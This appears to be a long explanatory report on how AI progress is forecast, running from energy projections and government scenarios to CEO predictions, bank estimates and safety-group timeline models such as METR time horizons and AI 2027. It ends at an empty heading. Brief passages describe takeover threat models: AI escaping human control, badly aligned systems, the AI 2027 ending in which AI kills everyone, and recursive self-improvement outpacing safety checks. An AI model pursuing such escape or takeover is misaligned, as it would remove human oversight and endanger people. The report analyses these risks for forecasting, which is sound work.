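Electricity use is easier to project because data centres and power lines take years to build. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy, forecast in 2025 that data centres would use more than 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. According to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*, expected server shipments were a key input. Servers sold this year will draw power for several years, so sales figures help predict future demand.

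The IEA barely changed its total when it revised its forecast in 2026, although much else had changed since the earlier one. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity and roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and were set to invest 75% more in 2026. The electricity needed for each AI task was falling quickly, but more people were using AI, and AI agents use a lot of power.

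Supply constraints kept the total unchanged. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the obstacles to new data centres. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 14% a year, slower than the 17% recorded in 2025. If demand kept growing at 17%, it would reach about 1,060 terawatt-hours in 2030. The IEA sees a chance of higher demand in the longer term and warns that a change in investor sentiment could alter the path.

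Anyone can check this forecast against each year's electricity use, but it covers only how much electricity AI will consume. The energy used per task is falling so fast that the same 950 terawatt-hours could support very different amounts of useful work.

### Scenarios for planners

In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose economists also made some of the productivity estimates above, published four possible paths for AI up to 2030, including both a slowdown in innovation and further advances. The OECD offers them as a baseline for analysing what AI's development might lead to, meaning a common starting point, not the most likely path.

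Britain's Government Office for Science, headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote its first set of AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023 but didn't publish them until April 2025. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, explains how the office made the originals and why it replaced them.

For the 2023 set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor, which gives 32 possible combinations. It then compared every pair of outcomes and removed the combinations that made no sense. Such a test might rule out a world in which AI barely improves yet escapes human control. Thirteen combinations remained. The experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative, and the office wrote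 a story for each.

The 2026 set uses nearly the same factors but entirely new evidence. In 2023, AI mostly meant chatbots. By 2026, the office cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. It also cites China's lead in models that anyone can download and a shift in American policy from safety towards growth.

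The office's main change to its method was to separate job losses from AI adoption. The 2023 scenarios combined them in one factor, which made it easy to assume that wider use of AI means fewer jobs. The office can now describe a world in which most firms use AI and most people still have work.

| AI by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Few firms adopt AI, the economy gains little, and security measures contain most harms. |
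| Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Open Frontier | Adoption is significant, many people lose jobs, and security measures fail to contain many harms. |
| As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most work, new jobs appear, and the economy booms. |
| As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Transformation Economy | AI pushes people out of most tasks, and the profits mostly go abroad. |
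| Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Growth is substantial, but job losses are widespread and badly aligned systems pose severe risks. |

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios show why the change was useful. AI is equally capable in both, and firms adopt it widely, but the effects on workers are opposite. A department that knew only how capable AI would be in 2030 still wouldn't know which scenario to prepare for.

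The office considers estimating likelihood outside the scope of its work. It argues that the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that collecting more data or calculating probabilities wouldn't remove this kind of uncertainty. The scenarios also aren't mutually exclusive, since the office expects the real future to contain elements of each and perhaps to move from one to another. Their probabilities therefore wouldn't have to add up to 100%, and few readers would know how to use them. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government so that departments can use them to test policies, but the real chance of a bad outcome would depend partly on what those departments did.

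### Are scenarios useful if nobody can score them?

If the real future will contain parts of all five scenarios, no event in 2030 can prove the set wrong. Forecasters improve by finding out where they were mistaken, and scenario writers may never find out. Projections from CBO and the IEA can at least be proved wrong.

The British office also makes predictions without putting numbers on them. It expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, and AI to become the main source of continued growth in British productivity. British productivity has grown so slowly that even a modest gain from AI could be the main source, so this prediction isn't necessarily much bolder than CBO's forecast, in which AI supplies less than a tenth of TFP growth. Readers can't tell whether "expected" means a 60% or a 95% chance, so they can't hold the office to its predictions.

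Single-number projections are easier to check, but only in part. In 2036 economists will be able to measure the size of the American economy but not how large it would have been without AI, so the 1% that CBO attributes to AI will remain an estimate. Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also harder than it looks, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked its expert panel about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

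Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, argue that planners need policies that hold up across many futures more than they need a date for AGI, and that officials should use AGI forecasts as scenarios to plan against. Dynan and colleagues also favour policies that are robust to different outcomes. Elmendorf's own first choice is better training and job placement for anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. American workers have needed this for decades, so the money would do some good even if AI had little effect on employment.

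Few policies are easy to justify in every future. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion in a future like Transformation Economy, but nothing in the others. It is worth funding if such a future has more than a 10% chance. If a department's experts put the chance anywhere between 20% and 60%, the department can go ahead without resolving their disagreement, but if their estimates run from 2% to 20%, it has to judge whether the chance is above 10%. The Government Office for Science leaves that judgement to each department, so two departments could use the same five scenarios and pay for very different precautions.

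## Company leaders, investment banks and industry analysts

The heads of AI companies often name a year when they expect AGI, whereas Britain's scenario writers decline to say which future is likely. Sarma and colleagues count leaders of frontier labs among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. Banks and consultancies estimate how much AI will add to output, and analysts publish annual judgements about which technologies are coming. Technology companies also forecast implicitly by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that will pay off only if demand for AI keeps growing.

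### Dates from company leaders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to use it. According to Dagens' *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, a news report on the essay, he expected "powerful AI" within one to two years, and by around 2027 computing clusters that could run millions of copies of it at superhuman speed. His forecast is unusually specific about the number and speed of the copies, but nobody has written a rule for deciding whether they count as geniuses.

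Such claims become even less precise when others repeat them. Dagens, citing Bloomberg, reported that Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of all white-collar jobs within five years. The better-known version, which he gave Axios in May 2025, covered only entry-level white-collar jobs.

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026). He also told Patel he had a hunch, which he put at about 50%, that it would take one to three years.

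His dates have been steady. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. His January 2026 forecast of one to two years gives the same window.

Amodei explains his method in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Since 2017 he has held that clever techniques matter little and that progress depends on a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training and a goal that models can keep getting closer to with more training. He says performance on many tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. For example, if going from 1 unit of training to 10 adds eight points to a test score, going from 10 to 100 adds another eight. He forecasts by extending this trend, and says progress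 has matched his expectations to within a year or two.

Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training that now drives much of the progress. Amodei replied that other companies had published such results for mathematics contests and that Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks. Outsiders can check the published results but not Anthropic's. Even if the trend in test scores is reliable, a forecaster must still judge which score amounts to a genius.

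Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made looser claims. In September 2025 he told Germany's *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). Chess programs already fit the second half of that description. The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) quotes him saying in New Delhi in February 2026 that he believed "early versions of true superintelligence" may be only a couple of years away, though he could be wrong. He expected superintelligence to do better research than the best scientists "at some point", which leaves open what the early versions would do.

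OpenAI's research targets are more precise. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

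People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with the definition, since human interns need help too. But OpenAI chose the definition, gathered the data and judged the result. A target also differs from a forecast, because a company can move staff and computing power towards meeting it.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a much more demanding definition of AGI, and his dates have moved a lot.

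| When he spoke | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | possibly "just a few years" | none given |
| July 2025 | 50% chance within five years | by 2030 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| Late May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

The first remark comes from Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, and the second from Infobae's *El director de Google DeepMind señala solo un 50% de probabilidad* (2025). In the 2025 interview Hassabis also proposed a test for AGI. Developers would try a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do, then let a few hundred of the world's best experts look for flaws for a month or two. If they found none, the system would be AGI. This test is stricter than the Metaculus criteria, except that it doesn't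 require a robot.

*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares Hassabis's January and May statements. In January, Hassabis said AGI should be able to produce a theory like general relativity, invent a new genre of art and match people's physical skills, and he called existing systems "nowhere near". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's approach, agrees with the January statement and expects no AGI this decade.

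Hassabis may have had good reasons to change his mind. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes his May estimate to growing confidence in the industry's technical approach, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) cites progress with AI agents. In April, however, he still listed memory, reasoning and learning from experience as unsolved problems.

His definition may also have loosened. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes it in October as the full range of human cognitive abilities, with no mention of physical ones. Dropping the physical skills could explain part of the shift, since he considered robotics far behind. He kept a hard test, though, which is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein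 had by 1915.

### Headline numbers from banks and consultancies

Banks and consultancies usually start from the same kind of data as the economists. In the best-known bank estimate, from March 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs wrote that generative AI could raise world output by 7% and add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years.

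They marked 13 of the 39 types of work activity in the US government's occupational database as open to automation. The database rates how difficult each activity is in each job on a seven-point scale, and they assumed that AI could do the 13 activities up to level 4. On these assumptions, AI could automate about a quarter of American work tasks, including 46% in office administration and 6% in construction. They also assumed that AI would replace workers where it could do at least half of the job and assist them where it could do less, and that most displaced workers would find other jobs.

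Goldman's estimate that a quarter of tasks are exposed to AI is close to Acemoglu's 19.9% of GDP, but its forecast gain is about 13 times as large. Goldman's 1.5 points a year add up to about 16% over a decade, compared with about 1.2% for Acemoglu. The difference in exposure explains a factor of only 1.25. Acemoglu also assumes that firms will automate just 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years, which explains a factor of about four. The rest has to come from larger gains in Goldman's forecast where firms do use AI.

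Goldman's ten-year estimate also has no fixed start date, because it covers the decade after widespread adoption. Weak productivity growth in 2026 therefore doesn't contradict it. The bank's economists later gave a date that can be checked, saying they expected a measurable effect on American growth from 2027. Their estimates of the annual gain ranged from about 0.3 to 3 percentage points, depending on how capable AI becomes and how fast firms adopt it, but news reports mostly repeated the 7% figure.

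McKinsey's best-known figure, also from 2023, is an estimate of potential value, not a forecast. The consultancy estimated what 63 uses of generative AI, such as drafting replies to customers, would be worth if companies adopted them widely, and reached a total of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. When it allowed for the pace of adoption, it estimated that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth up to 2040. The bottom of that range is about the same as CBO's adjustment. Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimate of $920 billion in annual benefits for the large American companies in the S&P 500 likewise assumed full adoption.

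Banks also make vaguer predictions. Dagens quotes David Mericle of Goldman Sachs as expecting job losses in industries exposed to AI to "increase meaningfully" in 2026, with no figure for what would count as meaningful. Goldman and Morgan Stanley earn fees when technology companies sell shares and bonds, so they benefit when investors are optimistic about AI.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner, an American firm that advises companies on buying technology, has drawn its hype cycle since 1995. The curve plots expectations for a technology over time. They climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover more slowly to a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream buyers use the technology. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement and estimate how many years it will take to reach the plateau, in bands such as two to five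 or more than ten.

A technology's position on Gartner's hype cycle describes the mood of buyers, and only the number of years until it brings major benefits is a forecast. In 2023 Gartner put generative AI at the "peak of inflated expectations" and expected major benefits within two to five years. In 2025 it moved generative AI into the "trough of disillusionment". *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late summer. Many buyers may have been disappointed, but the trough did not mean that sales were falling.

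The curve also implies that technologies in the trough will recover, but the evidence for this is poor. In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved through the stages roughly as predicted. More than 50 appeared in only one year's chart. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that about a fifth of technologies follow the whole path, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

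Those rates cover everything from minor gadgets to the internet, so they're a rough guide to the future of generative AI. But they suggest that investors shouldn't take a technology's place in the trough as a sign that it will recover.

### The State of AI Report's "AGI 2027"

Nathan Benaich, a venture investor, has published the State of AI Report every year since 2018. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them as hits, partial hits or misses. State of AI Report (2026) describes the rule for writing predictions as "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". Benaich and his co-authors never edit a prediction after publication, and they give a reason for each grade.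 They count 33 hits among the first 69.

They also grade their own predictions, which matters for close calls. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. They marked this a hit, although the model they cited scored 89.53%, below the best score of 90.88%, and had about a fifth as many parameters. They have been stricter about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China. That happened, but years too late, and they left the grade as a miss.

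State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the nine forecasts from the October 2026 edition. One is that an AI agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks once it has spent a month working for customers, even though the underlying model stays the same. Another is that Visa or Mastercard will decide who is liable for purchases AI agents make. The full text of the last forecast is "AGI 2027."

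This prediction has no named event or threshold. Its deadline is also unclear, because the next edition should appear around October 2027, before the year is over. The prediction might already be true under Altman's loose description of 2030, while Hassabis's test would require several hundred experts to search for two months and find nothing. In the Cybernews poll, about a fifth of researchers thought AGI had already arrived. Benaich does not include "AGI 2027" among the three predictions he picks for his own summary, where he writes that models remain uneven and that nobody has yet shown sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement in AI. The prediction may be partly a joke on the title of *AI 2027*. Benaich and his co-authors will have to pick a definition of AGI before they can grade it.

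### Spending as an implied forecast

Companies build data centres because they expect future demand, and Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) records $496.7 billion of capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in the first nine months of 2026, 93% more than a year earlier. Their operations brought in $498 billion over the same period. Benaich puts their planned capital spending for the whole year at about $733 billion.

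The implications of this spending for AI depend on how much it needs to earn. If the equipment lasts six years and investors want a return of 10% a year, $733 billion of spending has to bring in about $168 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take half of revenue, customers have to pay about $340 billion a year. Six years of spending at the same rate would need about $2 trillion a year in revenue, which is less than 2% of world output.

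That is nearly twenty times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in late summer, so the companies are betting on enormous commercial success. But the spending could pay off without AGI, since a system that did most economically valuable work as well as people would be worth far more than 2% of world output. Some of the spending would have happened without AI, because cloud computing and advertising need data centres too.

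The companies may also be spending out of fear of their rivals. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was a dramatically greater risk than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly on superintelligence was the bigger risk.

This reasoning can justify spending on a boom that the company thinks unlikely. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion now, and the money is wasted if demand for AI doesn't take off. If demand does take off and the company hasn't built, rivals will take business worth $500 billion to it. It should build if it thinks the chance of a boom is above 20%. Without rivals, it could build later, so building early might be worth only $150 billion in a boom, and the chance would need to be above about 67%. A decision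 to build therefore implies a much weaker belief in a boom when competitors are building too.

Investors disagree with the companies. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the same four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash from their operations. Of the five, only Microsoft generated enough cash from operations to cover its spending. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to spend more. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that four of the companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their quarterly results.

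AI customers also have money at stake. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. But many expected to wait years for a payoff, so their budgets aren't evidence that AI is already paying for itself.

### Inside information and self-interest

Unlike outside forecasters, company leaders see models months before the public does, know how much computing power they have ordered, and can watch their own researchers use the tools. This should help them most with predictions for the coming year. A prediction for 2030 depends on whether the next three generations of models keep improving at the same rate, and a model in testing today is little evidence of that. Even near-term predictions go wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Amodei's prediction that AI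 would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss, though Amodei says this already happens inside Anthropic.

Company leaders also benefit when people believe their forecasts. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese technology article, points out that OpenAI released a plan mentioning March 2028 on the same day in June that it confidentially filed to go public. Anthropic has also been preparing to go public. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* reports that, in a video for prospective shareholders, Amodei said AI could stop four diseases from being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. In his October 2024 essay, he counted the time from the arrival of powerful AI, but in the EconoTimes account he counts from now.

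Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis admitted some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take AI seriously. At Davos he also rejected Altman's suggestion that the industry had already passed AGI, and said AGI shouldn't become a marketing term.

Forecasts that hurt the forecaster's interests are easier to trust. Hassabis gained nothing obvious by telling Davos that AGI was five to ten years away while rivals were promising it in two. Neither did Google DeepMind by saying in October that AI hadn't noticeably sped up its own progress. Warnings are harder to interpret. Amodei's talk of mass unemployment invites regulation, but it also promotes his products to investors as powerful. Anthropic's staff are also optimistic in the company's own survey, which suggests that he isn't just saying this for effect. But they may be biased, since they chose to work there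 and many own shares.

A leader's predicted dates for AGI can also be compared with the company's purchases. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power if AGI was so close. Amodei answered that a company that bought enough to match its hoped-for revenue could go bankrupt if the money came even slightly late. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it means Anthropic's spending can't confirm his dates. Alphabet or Microsoft could survive the same mistake, so their spending reflects how much they can afford to lose more than when they expect AGI.

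OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher could provide better evidence than spending or interviews. Fortune (2026) describes the planned system as able to set its own research questions, which would make it far more capable than an intern that needs direction. OpenAI could let outside scientists judge whether those questions were good.

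## Safety-focused organisations and their models of AI timelines

OpenAI's target of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 is similar to the event that safety-focused organisations most want to forecast. If AI systems took over the work of AI researchers, each model could help build a better successor, which would help build the next one sooner. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a transcript from the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez warns that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts work on the next one.

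AI research could be automated inside one company before customers adopt anything and well before national productivity changes. Even an accurate forecast of economic growth might therefore give no warning, so safety-focused organisations try to forecast this automation directly, usually with a model of what causes it.

### Early models based on computing power

The best-known early forecast is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, using reference points such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. She then projected when somebody could afford that much, given trends in chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. Her median estimate was about 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published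 a model in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. His median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, both came close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this part of her model. The error matters because gains in algorithms multiply gains in computing power. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve by 30%, a millionfold increase in effective compute takes about nine years. If algorithms improve by 200% a year, it takes less than six.

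### How METR measures a time horizon

Most recent forecasts start from what AI agents can do rather than from the brain. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals on 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, took a few seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trades run 30 times faster. AI agents then tried each task about eight times.

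METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the agent's odds of success are (*h*/*t*) raised to the power β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five implies a β of about 0.86. An agent with a three-hour 50% horizon would then have an 80% chance on a 36-minute task, 36% on a six-hour task and 12% on a 30-hour task.

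Time horizons are averages over very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended, because agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

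The longest horizon of any model rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together. Using a larger set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) again estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

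### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, forecasters choose a horizon that would matter, count the doublings needed to reach it and multiply by the doubling time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives GPT-5 a horizon of three hours when it came out in August 2025. A working month is 167 hours, about 56 times as long, so reaching a month-long horizon would take 5.8 doublings. At seven months a doubling, that would take about 41 months, until around the end of 2028. At four months a doubling, it would take about 23 months, until July 2027.

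The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 15 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. The model could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of its upper limit. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it has added no models since May 2026. People had also been timed completing only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

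Anyone who extends the trend today is projecting from a range that METR can't measure well. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends it to a 2,000-hour working year, but leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. It presents its dates as conditional on the trend continuing, and its error bands don't include the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same.

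The calculation also treats every doubling as equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that AI has almost as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one. This made it much easier for AI to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't challenge the exponential growth, but trends that start with GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, include this easy stretch and may overstate how quickly agents will get through the later doublings.

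### The scenario in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project uses METR's measure as one input to a larger model. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the organisation after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Another member, Jonas Vollmer, works for a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic. The organisation's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story with appendices of numerical forecasts.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, summarises it in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The American government draws AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors. China steals the leading American model and stays close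 behind, which starts an arms race. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which different government decisions prevent this.

A story this detailed is much less likely to come true than any one of its parts. If it had five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story would have a 33% chance. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

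Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the AI 2027 story to forecast AI progress by comparing its pace with that of real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. At 65%, the period between full automation of coding and superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

### The AI Futures Model

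In December 2025 the project replaced the models behind the story with a new one, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces. The project dates several milestones, including these:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. |
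| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

Companies are unlikely ever to face the choices in the first two definitions, so it will be hard to tell exactly when either milestone has passed.

The model has three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. In the third, an intelligence explosion, AI does the research and rapidly improves itself. Throughout, the model projects how fast AI improves from AI labour, human staff and computing power, and better AI then supplies more labour. The team bases its projections of staff and computing power on past trends, but has to rely on judgement for much of the rest, such as how quickly research taste improves.

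The first stage originally depended on METR's time horizon, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much judgement it required. Between December and April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

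By a simple calculation, getting from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to three working years takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. The new rate cuts this to 48 months, and the lower requirement cuts it further to 42. So three-quarters of the reduction comes from the faster doubling time, which is based on data, and a quarter from Kokotajlo's opinion of one model. Even 42 months from early 2026 would end in mid-2029 or later, a year or more after his median. Much of the remaining gap comes from the forecasting model's assumptions that AI speeds up its own development and that doublings can get easier over time.

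### The updates of August and November 2026

By August the team had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need. It added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which it preferred, based on uplift, or how much faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 times. He thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would need an uplift of about 20 times. The excess therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. But estimates of the current uplift vary widely. The same calculation gives 33 months if the current uplift is 1.2 times, and 13 months if it is 4 times, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

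All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him a little more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because he chose the inputs for all three. The team acknowledged that wanting to confirm its existing views might have influenced its choices, although it had tried to make them without looking at the results first.

The largest change came on November 10, 2026, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR's main result was that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues applied that share to the extra 0.9 and took AI's own contribution to be a speed-up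 of about 1.7 times.

Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The project had made its December 2025 model more cautious on this point, and largely for that reason its dates for full automation of coding had moved three to five years later than the original model's.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Median date |
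|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: end of 2028; Lifland: about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | everyone on the team: 2027 |

The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. It used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

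| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
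| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with different inputs and discards every run that disagrees with METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs would remain. These runs are a good guide if the model was wrong because of its inputs, but they may have matched the estimate for the wrong reasons if the model left out something important. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion, and they describe that analysis as highly preliminary. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

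They published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably not ones that would change the main conclusions. They also warned that staff may overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. Several of the methods ignore any further acceleration from automation, which would make the forecast dates earlier. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress by much.

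The methods give similar dates partly because they share evidence. METR's report influenced the team most, but Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. The figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration was a guess. If AI caused only 40%, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.4 times instead of 1.7.

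### Criticisms and replies

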